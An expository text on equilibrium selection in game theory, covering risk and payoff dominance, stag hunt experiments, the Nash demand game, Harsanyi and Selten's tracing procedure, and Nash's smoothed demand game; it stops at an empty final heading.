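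Payoff dominance predicts stag in all 16 games, but a majority of players chose stag in only 7 of them in the final round. Risk dominance matched the majority's choice in 14. Of the remaining two games, one ended in an even split, and in the second, 60% of players chose hare although stag was risk-dominant.

Risk dominance was much less reliable as a guide to how many people would choose stag. In the eight games where stag was risk-dominant, between 40% and 97% chose it in the final round. In one of those games, the share rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. The size of the region of beliefs that supports stag was more informative than the test for risk dominance, which checks only whether that region exceeds one half. Among the games where stag was risk-dominant, people chose it much more often when the region was larger.

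Choices also depended on whether students played one game or several. In one game where hare was risk-dominant, only 20% of the students who played all 16 games chose stag at the end, but stag became common among students who played only that game. Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects. In sessions where stag was not risk-dominant, the share of subjects choosing it by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 100%. Risk dominance therefore predicted choices better than payoff dominance in the 16-game experiment, but it does not always predict what people choose.

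Risk aversion does not seem to explain the failures to coordinate. In another treatment, points determined a player's chance of winning a fixed prize of $35, which should make players risk-neutral in points. By the last round, play did not differ significantly from the main treatment in any of the games.

### Does talk help?

Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument by letting both players announce their intentions before each choice. In the game from the 1990 experiment, a player who plays safe gets 800 whatever the other player does, and so has no reason to lie. In a second game, a player who plays safe gets 900 if the other player takes the risk and 700 otherwise. Players therefore have a reason to promise to take the risk whatever they intend to do, as in van Damme's stag hunt.

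Players announced the risky choice about equally often in both games. When both had announced it, both followed through 93% of the time in the first game but only 25% of the time in the second. Even in a third game, where players had an incentive to be honest, about half of the announcements were for the safe choice, and play mostly settled on that choice. A credible message can help players reach the better equilibrium only if they try to use it for that purpose.

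The economist Joseph Farrell suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling if players decide what to do before they decide what to say, but less clear if they speak first. Charness tested this in *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, letting only one of the two players send a message. When the sender chose the message first, a message in favour of the efficient outcome led to the risky choice 94% of the time, compared with 35% without messages. When the sender was known to have chosen an action first, messages made no statistically detectable difference.

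The order of decisions cannot be the whole explanation, because the Manchester subjects also announced before they chose. In those experiments both players sent messages, which may have made the messages harder to interpret. Still, even in the game where Aumann's argument applies, talk raised the share of plays that reached the better equilibrium from 5.5% to 18.5%. Aumann gives a real reason for distrust, but people do not always treat such promises as empty.

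### Why payoff dominance cannot choose a division

Payoff dominance can rule out the wasteful equilibria of Nash's demand game. Every division that leaves something for both players payoff-dominates the equilibrium in which both demand everything. In the running example of dividing one unit of money, an even split also payoff-dominates the equilibrium in which both players randomise between demands of 0.4 and 0.6. The even split gives them utilities of 0.5 and 1.414, while randomising gives them expected utilities of 0.4 and 1.265.

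Payoff dominance never ranks one efficient division above another, because if both players preferred one, the other would not be efficient. For example, moving from an even split to the Nash solution raises player 1's utility to 0.667 but lowers player 2's to 1.155. A theory that chooses among efficient divisions therefore needs another criterion. Risk dominance can still be used, because deviation losses can differ between divisions.

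## Risk dominance applied to bargaining

In both the unanimity game and the demand game, the division that risk dominance selects is the Nash solution.

### The unanimity game

Suppose the players in the running example are unsure whether to settle on x = 0.6 or x = 0.8. In the unanimity game they gain only if they name the same division, so their utilities are:

| | Player 2 names 0.6 | Player 2 names 0.8 |
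|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names 0.6 | 0.6, 1.265 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 names 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.894 |

A player who deviates alone ends up with nothing, so each player's deviation loss is its whole gain from the agreement. The product of the two losses is therefore the Nash product. It is 0.759 at x = 0.6 and 0.716 at x = 0.8, so the first division risk-dominates the second. The Nash solution, at x = 2/3, has a product of 0.770 and risk-dominates every other efficient division. Harsanyi and Selten proved that in any unanimity game where a single agreement has the largest Nash product, that agreement risk-dominates all the others.

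They wanted to reproduce Nash's bargaining theory, and they say in a passage that appears in the seminar Kuhn and colleagues published that "the Nash-property is not an unintended by-product of our theory". The agreement between the two theories is therefore weak evidence for the Nash solution. The axioms for two-by-two games give it better support, since they do not refer to bargaining or the Nash product. Other selection methods can favour a different division even in the unanimity game. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) find that the outcome in a learning population can depend on whether people make mistakes at random or only in directions that could benefit them.

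### The demand game

In the demand game, a player who deviates by asking for less still gets what it asked for. The same two divisions now give these utilities:

| | Player 2 demands 0.4 | Player 2 demands 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 0.6 | 0.6, 1.265 | 0.6, 0.894 |
| Player 1 demands 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.894 |

Call the division at x = 0.6 A and the division at x = 0.8 B. Write a₁ and a₂ for the players' utility gains at A, and b₁ and b₂ for their gains at B. Player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers A. The four deviation losses are:

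| | Loss from leaving A | Loss from leaving B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | a₁ = 0.6 | b₁ − a₁ = 0.2 |
| Player 2 | a₂ − b₂ = 0.371 | b₂ = 0.894 |

When player 1 leaves A, it asks for too much and loses everything. When it leaves B, it asks for less than it could have had and loses only the difference. Player 2 is in the opposite position. Division A risk-dominates if

a₁(a₂ − b₂) > (b₁ − a₁)b₂.

Multiplying out gives

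a₁a₂ − a₁b₂ > b₁b₂ − a₁b₂.

The term a₁b₂ cancels from both sides, leaving a₁a₂ > b₁b₂, which compares the two Nash products. In the example, the products of the losses are 0.222 at A and 0.179 at B. Each is 0.537 less than the corresponding Nash product, so the ranking is the same as in the unanimity game even though the losses differ.

### Other demands

This derivation compares two divisions and lets each player make only the two corresponding demands. In the actual game, player 1 could also demand any other amount, such as 0.7. *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game* (Kamijo, 2023) shows that these other demands do not change the result.

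Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will demand either 0.4 or 0.2. A demand below 0.6 always succeeds, but so does 0.6, which gives player 1 more. A demand between 0.6 and 0.8 succeeds only when player 2 demands 0.2, and in that case 0.8 succeeds too. A demand above 0.8 always fails. Player 1's best demand is therefore 0.6 or 0.8, and by a similar argument, player 2's best demand is 0.4 or 0.2.

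Kamijo then applies the definition of risk dominance that Harsanyi and Selten use for larger games. Each player starts by estimating what the other will do. Player 2 should demand 0.4 only if it is at least 70.7% sure that player 1 will demand 0.6, because a demand of 0.2 is certain to succeed. Player 1 does not know how confident player 2 is, so it treats every degree of confidence from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It concludes that player 2 will demand 0.4 with probability 29.3%. A demand of 0.8 is then worth 0.8 × 0.707 = 0.566 to player 1, which is less than the 0.6 it can get for certain by demanding 0.6.

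Player 2 reasons the same way. Player 1 should demand 0.8 only if it is at least 75% sure that player 2 will demand 0.2, so player 2 assigns a 25% probability to a demand of 0.8. Demanding 0.4 is then worth 0.949 to player 2, and demanding 0.2 is worth 0.894. Both players' calculations lead to x = 0.6, so it risk-dominates x = 0.8 in the full game as well.

The probabilities in this calculation, 25% and 29.3%, are the players' risk limits in Zeuthen's theory when player 1 proposes 0.8 and player 2 proposes 0.6. Player 1 has the lower limit and gives way, as Zeuthen's principle requires. Here the concession follows from how each player estimates the other's behaviour, though one could still ask why a player should treat all degrees of confidence as equally likely.

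Kamijo proves that both players always arrive at the division with the larger Nash product, unless the two products are equal. Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich had already shown this in 2013 for two standard families of utility functions with risk aversion. Kamijo's theorem covers all concave utility functions and some convex ones, such as x², which describe people who like risk. If several divisions tie for the largest Nash product, none of them risk-dominates another, but each risk-dominates every division with a smaller product.

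Kamijo also writes that utility need not rise with a player's share, which would extend the theorem to people who care about fairness. But his argument about other demands relies on players wanting larger shares. If player 1 dislikes getting more than half, they may prefer a demand of 0.5 to both 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.5 succeeds against either of player 2's demands.

The theorem compares only efficient equilibria. The same method also rules out the equilibrium in which both players demand everything, because a smaller demand is better if there is any chance that the other player will demand less than everything. The theorem does not cover equilibria in which players randomise.

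### More than two players

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten applied their theory to several other bargaining games. As van Damme reports, they found that the product rule holds in unanimity games with any number of players.

The reason is similar to the one for two players. Suppose everyone must name the same agreement, either A or B. A player who would gain a from A and b from B will name A if it thinks the probability that all the others will name A is above b/(a + b). If the others treat all of its possible beliefs about that probability as equally likely, they expect it to name A with probability a/(a + b) and B with probability b/(a + b). Each player then multiplies its own gain from each agreement by every other player's probability of naming that agreement. The denominators are the same for A and B, so every player prefers the agreement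 with the larger product of everyone's gains.

The simple product rule fails when an agreement does not need everyone's consent. Harsanyi and Selten studied one seller who has an indivisible object to sell to one of n identical buyers. The object is worth nothing to the seller and 1 to each buyer. In their solution, everyone proposes the price

p = (2ⁿ − 1)/(2ⁿ − 1 + n).

The price is 0.5 with one buyer, 0.6 with two, 0.7 with three and about 0.99 with ten. Multiplying all the players' gains would give a price of 1/(n + 1), which falls as buyers join.

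The formula follows if everyone names a price at the same time and the seller trades with a randomly chosen buyer among those who named hers. Take two buyers and the prices 0.5 and 0.6. A buyer gains 0.5 at the lower price and 0.4 at the higher one, so the seller expects each buyer to name 0.6 with a probability of 4/9. She needs only one buyer to match her price, which happens with a probability of 0.691 if she names 0.6 and 0.802 if she names 0.5. Naming 0.6 is therefore worth 0.415 to her and naming 0.5 is worth 0.401. The second buyer makes the higher price less risky for her; with a single buyer, the values would be 0.267 and 0.278, and she would prefer 0.5.

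In an ordinary market, a second buyer would push the price to 1, because each buyer would outbid the other at any lower price. The price rises more slowly here because each buyer names a price once, without seeing the others' bids, and a bid above the seller's price wins nothing.

### An outside option

Harsanyi and Selten also considered two risk-neutral players who divide a dollar when player 1 has an outside option worth α. In their solution, player 1 receives the larger of √α and 1/2. An option worth up to a quarter of the dollar makes no difference, while an option worth 0.36 raises player 1's share to 0.6.

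The square root follows if player 1 either takes the option or names a division, while player 2 names a division at the same time. Suppose α is 0.36 and the players are considering an even split and a split that gives player 1 0.6. Player 1 will name the 0.6 split only if it is more than 60% sure that player 2 will too, because otherwise the option is worth more. It will name the even split only if it is more than 72% sure that player 2 will name the even split. Player 2 treats all of player 1's possible beliefs as equally likely, so it expects player 1 to name the 0.6 split with probability 40%, name the even split with probability 28%, and otherwise opt out. Naming the 0.6 split is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to player 2, while naming the even split is worth 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14.

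Player 2's expected gain from naming a split that gives player 1 x is (1 − x)(1 − α/x), which is largest at x = √α. A higher x leaves less for player 2 but makes player 1 less likely to opt out. If α is below a quarter, player 1 never wants to opt out when choosing between two nearly even splits, so the comparison reduces to comparing their Nash products, which selects x = 1/2.

When α is 0.36, player 1 initially prefers to opt out because it is not confident enough of a match on either split. The tracing procedure then gradually makes player 1 more confident that player 2 will name the 0.6 split, until naming that split is better than opting out. Under Nash's formula with the option as the disagreement point, player 1 would instead get 0.68.

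### Comparisons that go in a circle

Risk dominance compares equilibria in pairs. In the unanimity and demand games, these comparisons always produce a consistent ranking, because the efficient division with the larger Nash product dominates the other. In other games, the comparisons can be intransitive: A can dominate B and B can dominate C while C dominates A. Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave an example.

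For example, it can happen in a small symmetric game where two players each choose A, B or C. The table shows a player's payoff for each combination of its own choice and the other player's.

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Matching on A, B or C is a strict equilibrium that gives each player 5, so payoff dominance cannot choose among them. A player loses 5 by switching alone from A to B but only 2 by switching from B to A, so A risk-dominates B. The corresponding losses are 4 and 2 between B and C, so B risk-dominates C, and 4 and 3 between C and A, so C risk-dominates A. The larger strategy sets do not cause this cycle, because a player who is unsure which of two choices the other will make never does best with the third.

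Such circles are a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to select an equilibrium in every game. They matter less for the two-player bargaining games above, where the Nash product prevents them.

One proposed repair uses the strength of each comparison as well as its direction. In Güth and Kalkofen's theory, which van Damme describes, a player at one equilibrium considers the probability that the others will switch to another. The player's resistance is the highest such probability at which the player would still stay. In the game above, each player's resistance at A against B is 5/7 (about 71%), because a player at A would stay unless the other were more than 71% likely to switch to B.

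Güth and Kalkofen combine the players' resistances into a single number for each pair of equilibria. They then select the equilibrium whose strongest opposition is weakest, using the next strongest to break ties. This is resistance dominance:

| Equilibrium | Strongest resistance against it | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57, from C | 0.29, from B |
| B | 0.71, from A | 0.33, from C |
| C | 0.67, from B | 0.43, from A |

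The method selects A, even though C risk-dominates A, because C's advantage over A is smaller than A's over B or B's over C. The players' resistances are equal in this game, so combining them is easy. When they differ, there are several ways to combine them, and van Damme notes that the choice of method can change which equilibrium the theory selects.

Selten addressed this gap in 1995 with axioms that allow only one way of combining resistances. They apply to games with two strategies per player and two strict equilibria that share no strategies, where each player's incentive to switch depends linearly on the probabilities of the others' choices. In two-by-two games, his measure favours the same equilibrium as the product of deviation losses, so it cannot remove the circle above by itself, but it does give a strength for each comparison. In larger games it can disagree with Harsanyi and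 Selten's original definition. For two-player games with private information, van Damme reports that the measure is closely related to a generalised Nash product that Harsanyi and Selten proposed in 1972.

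## The tracing procedure and Harsanyi and Selten's full theory

Comparisons by risk dominance can end in a tie or form a cycle, and Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that selects an equilibrium even then. Their 1988 book sets out a method that breaks any finite game into simpler ones and solves those with the tracing procedure.

### One answer for every game

As van Damme presents it, the theory rests on three demands:

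- It recommends exactly one strategy (possibly a randomised one) to each player.
- The recommendation is self-enforcing, so it must be a Nash equilibrium.
- It applies to every game, whatever the context in which the game arises.

Harsanyi and Selten call the third demand endogenous expectations. The players' expectations of each other must depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, not on history or custom. So two drivers who must both keep left or both keep right would have to toss coins, even in a country where everyone has always kept left.

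The demands also imply that a symmetric game has a symmetric solution. In the earlier example, two players must name the same division of four coins, either 3–1 or 1–3, and the only equilibrium that treats them alike is the randomised one. Each player names its own favourite three-quarters of the time. They name different divisions in 62.5% of plays, and each expects 0.75 coins, which is less than the one coin that the worse-off player gets in either division.

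In games with several moves, the theory requires players to treat any later part that forms a game of its own as if nothing had come before it. They cannot read an opponent's earlier move as a sign of what the opponent intends, so the theory conflicts with forward induction. Van Damme considers the two approaches incompatible but finds each coherent.

### The prior guess

The tracing procedure starts from a guess about what each player will do. In the earlier stag hunt, hunting stag yields a payoff of 4 against a stag hunter and 0 against a hare hunter, while hunting hare yields 3 and 2, respectively.

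As in Kamijo's analysis of the demand game, each player treats all of the other's possible beliefs about which equilibrium will be played as equally likely. Player 1 hunts stag only if player 1 assigns the stag equilibrium a probability z above 2/3, so player 2 expects player 1 to hunt stag with probability 1/3. Player 1 forms the same expectation about player 2. Given these expectations, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 1.33 and hunting hare has one of 2.33, so both players choose hare, the risk-dominant strategy.

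In every two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, this method agrees with the comparison of deviation losses. Suppose player 1 hunts stag only if it believes player 2 will do so with probability at least c₁. The prior probability that player 1 hunts stag is then 1 − c₁. Player 2 prefers stag if 1 − c₁ is above c₂, that is, if c₁ + c₂ is below 1. Player 1's calculation gives the same condition, so both players immediately arrive at the same equilibrium.

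With more than two players, the result can depend on whether each player treats the others' choices as linked or independent. Suppose three hunters each get 1 if all of them hunt stag, while a stag hunter gets nothing if anyone hunts hare. Hunting hare gives 0.3 for certain. In Harsanyi and Selten's construction, each hunter first assumes that the other two will follow the same equilibrium, and chooses stag if z, the probability that they both hunt stag, is above 0.3. This gives a prior probability of 0.7 that any one hunter chooses stag. The priors are then treated as independent, so the chance that both of the others hunt stag is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Stag is the better choice because 0.49 is more than the 0.3 from hunting hare.

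Van Damme reports an objection from Werner Güth, who argued that tying the opponents' choices together in this way can be misleading. Güth proposed giving each opponent a separate probability, drawn independently. A hunter in the example then chooses stag only if the product of the two probabilities is above 0.3, which happens about 34% of the time. The chance that both of the others hunt stag falls to about 11%, and hare becomes the better choice. Both calculations use the same payoffs, and neither construction follows from the players' rationality alone.

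### Following the path

The best replies to a prior guess do not always form an equilibrium. The linear tracing procedure adjusts them gradually, by giving each player this payoff:

(1 − t) × (payoff against the prior guess) + t × (payoff against the other player's current strategy).

Each player replies to the guess at t = 0 and plays the true game at t = 1. The procedure starts with the equilibrium at t = 0 and follows it as t rises, until it reaches an equilibrium of the true game. Van Damme suggests reading t as the players' confidence in the solution they have reached so far.

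Suppose the prior guess in the stag hunt is that player 1 will hunt stag with probability 0.5 and player 2 with probability 0.9. Player 1 expects 3.6 from stag and 2.9 from hare, so it starts with stag. Player 2 expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, so it starts with hare. As t rises, their payoffs are:

| | From stag | From hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, while player 2 hunts hare | 3.6(1 − t) | 2.9(1 − t) + 2t |
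| Player 2, while player 1 hunts stag | 2(1 − t) + 4t | 2.5(1 − t) + 3t |

If the other player did not switch first, player 1 would switch from stag to hare at t ≈ 0.26, and player 2 would switch from hare to stag at t ≈ 0.33. Player 1 therefore switches first. Player 2 then no longer has a reason to switch, so both hunt hare from then on.

If the prior for player 1 were 0.6 instead of 0.5, player 2 would switch first, at t ≈ 0.17, and the path would end with both players hunting stag. The outcome therefore depends on the prior as well as the game.

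In the earlier bargaining game with an outside option worth 0.36, player 1 switches at t = 0.28 from opting out to naming the 0.6 split.

### When the path splits

If the priors in the stag hunt are 0.55 and 0.9, both players want to switch at the same moment. Separate paths lead from there to the stag equilibrium, the hare equilibrium and the equilibrium in which each player hunts stag two-thirds of the time, so the linear procedure doesn't select one.

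Such ties are rare if the prior is arbitrary, but symmetry produces them easily. In the game with four coins, suppose the prior is that each player names each of the two divisions with probability one-half. Each player then starts by naming its own favourite, and both want to switch to the other's favourite at t = 0.5.

Harsanyi and Selten handle these cases with the logarithmic tracing procedure. It adds a small term to each player's payoff, proportional to the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities with which the player uses its strategies. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so players use every strategy with positive probability. The procedure then has a single starting point and, normally, a single smooth path from it. It follows this path to t = 1 and then shrinks the extra term towards zero. In both of the tied examples, it leads to the randomised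 equilibrium.

Harsanyi and Selten's account of this construction had gaps, which Schanuel, Simon and Zame (1991) repaired in *The Algebraic Geometry of Games and the Tracing Procedure*. The path need not be a single curve for some sizes of the extra term, and the original argument did not guarantee that the endpoints would converge as the term shrank. Van Damme reports that Schanuel and colleagues proved that the first problem arises for only finitely many sizes and that the limit exists. They also showed that the result matches that of the linear procedure whenever the linear procedure gives a unique answer, as it does for almost all priors.

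### The full procedure

Tracing is one part of a longer procedure, which van Damme sets out. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. **Perturb the game.** Assume that at every decision, each available action has the same small probability of being chosen by mistake. Solve this version and let the probability shrink to zero.
2. **Decompose it.** Find groups of players whose incentives do not depend on anyone outside the group. Solve the smallest groups first and insert their solutions into the rest of the game.
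3. **Reduce it.** Remove inferior strategies. A strategy is inferior if another one is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to others besides. Merge strategies that are duplicates.
4. **Form candidates.** Find the smallest sets of strategies that players have no reason to leave if they expect everyone else to stay inside. Trace each set from the guess that players choose all its strategies equally often. A strict equilibrium is a set of this kind by itself.
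5. **Compare the candidates.** Keep those that the others dominate least, with payoff dominance taking priority over risk dominance. Repeat until no more drop out.
6. **Trace again if several remain.** Start from the average of the remaining candidates and replace them with the result. Compare it with the candidates that dropped out in the last round.

If the players in the running example make their demands in whole cents, demanding nothing is inferior, because a demand of 1 cent does better. Once neither player would deliberately demand nothing, demanding the full 100 cents is also inferior, and the wasteful equilibrium disappears. The 99 efficient divisions that leave something for both players are strict equilibria, so all of them become candidates. None payoff-dominates another. By Kamijo's result, the one with the largest Nash product risk-dominates the rest, so player 1 gets 67 cents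 and player 2 gets 33.

The last step also selects an equilibrium when risk dominance forms a cycle. In the earlier game with strategies A, B and C, all three matching equilibria remain. Their average has each player choosing A, B and C equally often. If each player expects this of the other, A is worth 3 and B and C are worth 2.67 each. Both players choose A, and the path stays there.

The procedure gives a definite result in these examples, but each step needs its own justification. For instance, someone could accept risk dominance and reject the rule for breaking ties. Van Damme also notes that the 1988 book does not prove that the limit in the first step always exists. The book refers instead to an unpublished paper from 1977.

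### Small changes, different answers

Listing the same strategy twice can change the theory's answer. In an example from van Damme, player 2 gets to move only if player 1 makes one of two mistakes, and player 2's best response depends on which mistake is more likely. The theory assumes that each strategy is equally likely to be played by mistake. If the game lists one of the two mistaken strategies under two names, that mistake becomes twice as likely, and player 2's recommended response changes. The third step merges duplicates, but only after the first step has assigned the probabilities. This is awkward for a theory that is supposed to depend only on a game's structure, since a second name for the same strategy gives nobody a new option.

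The perturbations can also lead the theory to select a weakly dominated strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A strategy that is dominated in the original game may not be dominated once everyone makes mistakes.

Small changes in payoffs can have large effects too. In the game with four coins, suppose player 1's utility from the 3–1 division rises from 3 to 3.01. The products of deviation losses are then 3.01 and 3, so the theory selects 3–1 outright. Player 1's expected utility rises from 0.75 to 3.01, and player 2's from 0.75 to 1. If player 1's utility falls to 2.99 instead, the theory selects 1–3. Players who use the theory therefore need to agree very closely about the payoffs.

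Some jumps are unavoidable for any theory that always selects one equilibrium. The earlier version of the stag hunt, in which joint hare hunting has a payoff of x, shows why. Hunting stag is the only equilibrium when x is below 0, and hunting hare is the only one when x is above 3. In between there is also a randomised equilibrium, but its probability of stag rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 3, whereas a gradual change from stag to hare would require it to fall. The selected equilibrium must therefore change abruptly at some value of x, and the theory only determines which value.

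### Consistency

Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, proved a more general result against selection. They considered three properties:

- Existence: the theory gives at least one solution to every game.
- One-person rationality: if there is only one player, the solutions are the choices that maximise that player's payoff.
- Consistency: if some players commit to their part of a solution, the remaining players' part is a solution of the game that is left.

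The last two properties imply that every solution is a Nash equilibrium. If all players but one commit to their strategies, the remaining player faces a one-person problem, and that player's strategy must be the best choice. Norde and colleagues showed that a theory with all three properties has to accept every equilibrium, so it cannot select among them.

An extended stag hunt shows why. Add a warden who can either leave the hunters alone or pay a bonus of 2 to anyone who hunts hare. The warden gets 0 for leaving them alone. For paying the bonus, the warden gets 1 if player 1 hunts stag and −1 if player 1 hunts hare. With the bonus, hare is better for each hunter whatever the other does. If both hunters chose stag, or randomised as in the ordinary stag hunt, the warden would pay the bonus and they would switch to hare. In the extended game's only equilibrium, both hunt hare and the warden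 leaves them alone.

By existence, this equilibrium must be the solution. If the warden commits to leaving the hunters alone, the game becomes the ordinary stag hunt, and by consistency joint hare hunting must be a solution of it. A similar example with a bonus for stag shows that joint stag hunting must be a solution too, so the theory cannot select between the two.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives up consistency. It selects hare in the game with the warden and, because payoff dominance has priority, stag in the game without one. This seems defensible, because a warden who has committed to staying out is different from one who stays out only because the hunters are expected to hunt hare. But the strategies it selects for the hunters can then change when a third player commits to doing what the hunters already expected.

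The theorem also applies only to theories that cover every finite game. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) points out that a theory limited to a narrower class of games can have all three properties and still reject some Nash equilibria. One such class is ordinal potential games, in which a single function of the players' strategies rises exactly when a player who changes strategy alone becomes better off. The stag hunt is in this class, and so is the unanimity game if every proposal leaves something for both players. A theory of bargaining might therefore avoid the problem by covering fewer games than Harsanyi and Selten's does.

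Other combinations of properties also rule out selection. In *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, Crescenzi (2025) shows that any theory that rejects some Nash equilibria must violate at least one of two properties, joint dominance and merging consistency. Joint dominance requires that if every player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, those strategies are a solution. Merging consistency requires that a combination of strategies that solves two games also solves the game that pools each player's strategies from both.

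In the stag hunt, for example, if player 2 can only hunt hare, then hare is player 1's best choice, so joint hare hunting is a solution by joint dominance. The same is true if player 1 can only hunt hare. Pooling these two games gives the full stag hunt, so joint hare hunting must be a solution of the full game too. The same steps show that joint stag hunting is also a solution.

Merging consistency is the easier property to reject. In each small game, one player has no choice and the other knows exactly what to expect, but pooling the games creates the uncertainty about the other player that makes selection necessary. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) describes a related theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, in which a combination that solves two games must also solve any weighted average of them.

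### How hard is the answer to find?

Players can use a selection theory only if they can work out its answer. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium that the linear tracing procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and nobody knows a fast method for them.

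Finding any equilibrium is thought to be hard, but it is easy to check a proposed one by testing whether either player could gain by deviating. There is no comparable check for whether an equilibrium lies at the end of the path from a particular prior. Goldberg and colleagues based their proof on the problem of following a line through an enormous network from a given starting point to its other end, a problem with no known general shortcut. The path may also turn back, so that t must fall for a while before rising again. Goldberg and colleagues constructed examples for the broader family of path-following methods to which tracing belongs, in which the number of reversals grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

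The result also holds for approximate equilibria and for several practical algorithms that imitate the tracing procedure, including when they start from the guess that all strategies are equally likely. But it concerns the worst case, and in the demand game the players only need to find the largest Nash product. The difficulty matters more for the claim that the theory can guide rational players in every game, since in some large games they may have no practical way to find out what it recommends.

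### A test on 1,487 games

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) ran a modified version of the theory on a large set of games as a benchmark for predicting human play. In each game, two players choose whole numbers from a given range, and their points depend on their own number and a bonus rule. In one example, players choose from 5 to 14, score their number minus two, and each get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 6.

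They drew 1,500 games at random from a family of 883,320, used software to compute the equilibria, and obtained a single prediction for 1,487 games. Of these, 467 had only one symmetric equilibrium, so no selection was necessary. One game had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. The modified procedure compared groups of equilibria by payoffs and then by a measure of risk, and it rarely required tracing. It was limited to symmetric equilibria because participants could not know which role they were in.

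The human data came from 4,249 people, each of whom played one game once. About 30% chose the number with the highest probability in the selected equilibrium. A cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes that people reason to different depths, did slightly worse, at 28.5%. But more than half chose a number with zero probability in the selected equilibrium.

To compare whole distributions of choices, Manning and Horton assumed that people follow each equilibrium prediction 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random. They applied the same adjustment to AI agents based on the language model GPT-4o, which they had instructed to reason strategically to different depths. On average, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as the selected equilibria did, and 1.22 times as much as a guess that treated every number as equally likely. The equilibria therefore predicted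 slightly worse than that guess.

This is weak evidence against the selection rules themselves. People playing an unfamiliar game once may not play any equilibrium, and almost a third of the games had only one symmetric equilibrium to select. The test also used a simplified procedure. But the result suggests that Harsanyi and Selten's theory is a poor guide to what someone will do in a new game, even when a computer can find the equilibrium it selects.

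## Selection by small errors and small uncertainty

Harsanyi and Selten leave the game unchanged and model how the players reason about it. In 1953, Nash instead changed the demand game slightly, so that the players could not be sure which demands were compatible, and asked which equilibria remain as this uncertainty becomes very small. Later theorists tried other kinds of uncertainty, some of which select different divisions.

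### Nash's smoothed demand game

In the ordinary demand game, a player who asks for slightly too much loses everything. Nash replaced this sharp cutoff with a gradual one. Suppose the players in the running example know that there is at least one unit of money to divide, and that there may be a little more. If their demands, d₁ and d₂, add up to one or less, the demands are certainly compatible. If the sum exceeds one by e, they are compatible with probability P(e), which drops quickly towards zero as e grows.

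Player 1's expected utility is d₁ · P(e). A higher demand pays more if it succeeds but is less likely to succeed. Let k be the proportional rate at which P falls as the demands rise, −P′/P. Player 1 gains by asking for more as long as the proportional rise in its utility, 1/d₁, is above k. Player 2's utility is 2√d₂, which rises at the proportional rate 1/(2d₂). In equilibrium neither player wants to change its demand, so

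1/d₁ = k and 1/(2d₂) = k.

Both conditions contain the same k because a single event determines whether both players get paid, and so d₁ = 2d₂. As the uncertainty shrinks, the sum of the demands approaches one, so player 1's share approaches two-thirds, as in the Nash solution.

For example, let P(e) = exp(−e²/2s²), where s measures the width of the blur. With s = 0.1, the players demand 0.677 and 0.338, which together exceed the amount available by about 0.015. With s = 0.01, they demand 0.6668 and 0.3334.

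A more general argument does not need a formula for P. The pair of demands that maximises the product of both utilities and P is an equilibrium. If player 1 alone changes its demand, player 2's utility from its own demand stays the same, so player 1 could raise its expected utility only by raising the product, which is already at its maximum. The same is true of player 2. The maximum is at least 0.770, because the Nash solution gives that product with certainty. When P is close to zero everywhere except very near the feasible set, only demands close to the Nash solution can have such a high product.

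So some equilibrium always approaches the Nash solution, but others may survive too. Suppose P falls exponentially from the edge, with k equal to 100 as soon as the demands exceed one unit. If player 1 gets more than 0.01, the proportional gain from asking for more is below 100, so player 1 does not ask for more. The same is true of player 2 above 0.005. Almost every efficient division is therefore still an equilibrium. For only one to survive, P has to start flat, so that asking for slightly too much carries almost no risk at first.

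Nash claimed, with only an informal argument, that his solution is the only equilibrium that survives every smoothing in a broad class. As Duman and Trockel recount, several theorists later worked out the mathematics, and van Damme's 1987 version proves the claim by showing that the Nash solution survives every smoothing in the class and that, under at least one smoothing, no other equilibrium survives.

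### What justifies the blur?

In their textbook *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics of Nash's argument but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Nash had shown that perturbing the game in a certain way singles out his solution. He had not explained why players in the original game, who know exactly which demands are compatible, should care about the perturbed one.

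The objection has less force if the smoothing represents real uncertainty, since bargainers are often unsure how much there is to divide. But then each bargainer's beliefs matter. Duman and Trockel changed the smoothing by raising the probability that the demands are compatible to a different power for each player. They proved that, for any efficient division in which both players gain, some choice of powers makes it the only stable outcome. They concluded that the Nash solution is no more stable than the other divisions of this kind.

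In the running example, suppose player 1 is more pessimistic than player 2, and player 1's estimate of the chance that two demands are compatible is always the square of player 2's. When player 2 thinks the chance is 90%, for example, player 1 thinks it is 81%. Player 1's k is then twice player 2's. If k now stands for player 2's value, the conditions become 1/d₁ = 2k and 1/(2d₂) = k, so the players split the money equally.

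The divisions are still not equally well supported. If the players share the same information about the size of the pie, they should assign the same probability to a given pair of demands fitting within it, and the Nash solution follows. The other solutions require the players to disagree about that probability. Duman and Trockel's result shows that Nash's argument depends on the players agreeing, which his smoothing assumes.

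### Errors in the demands

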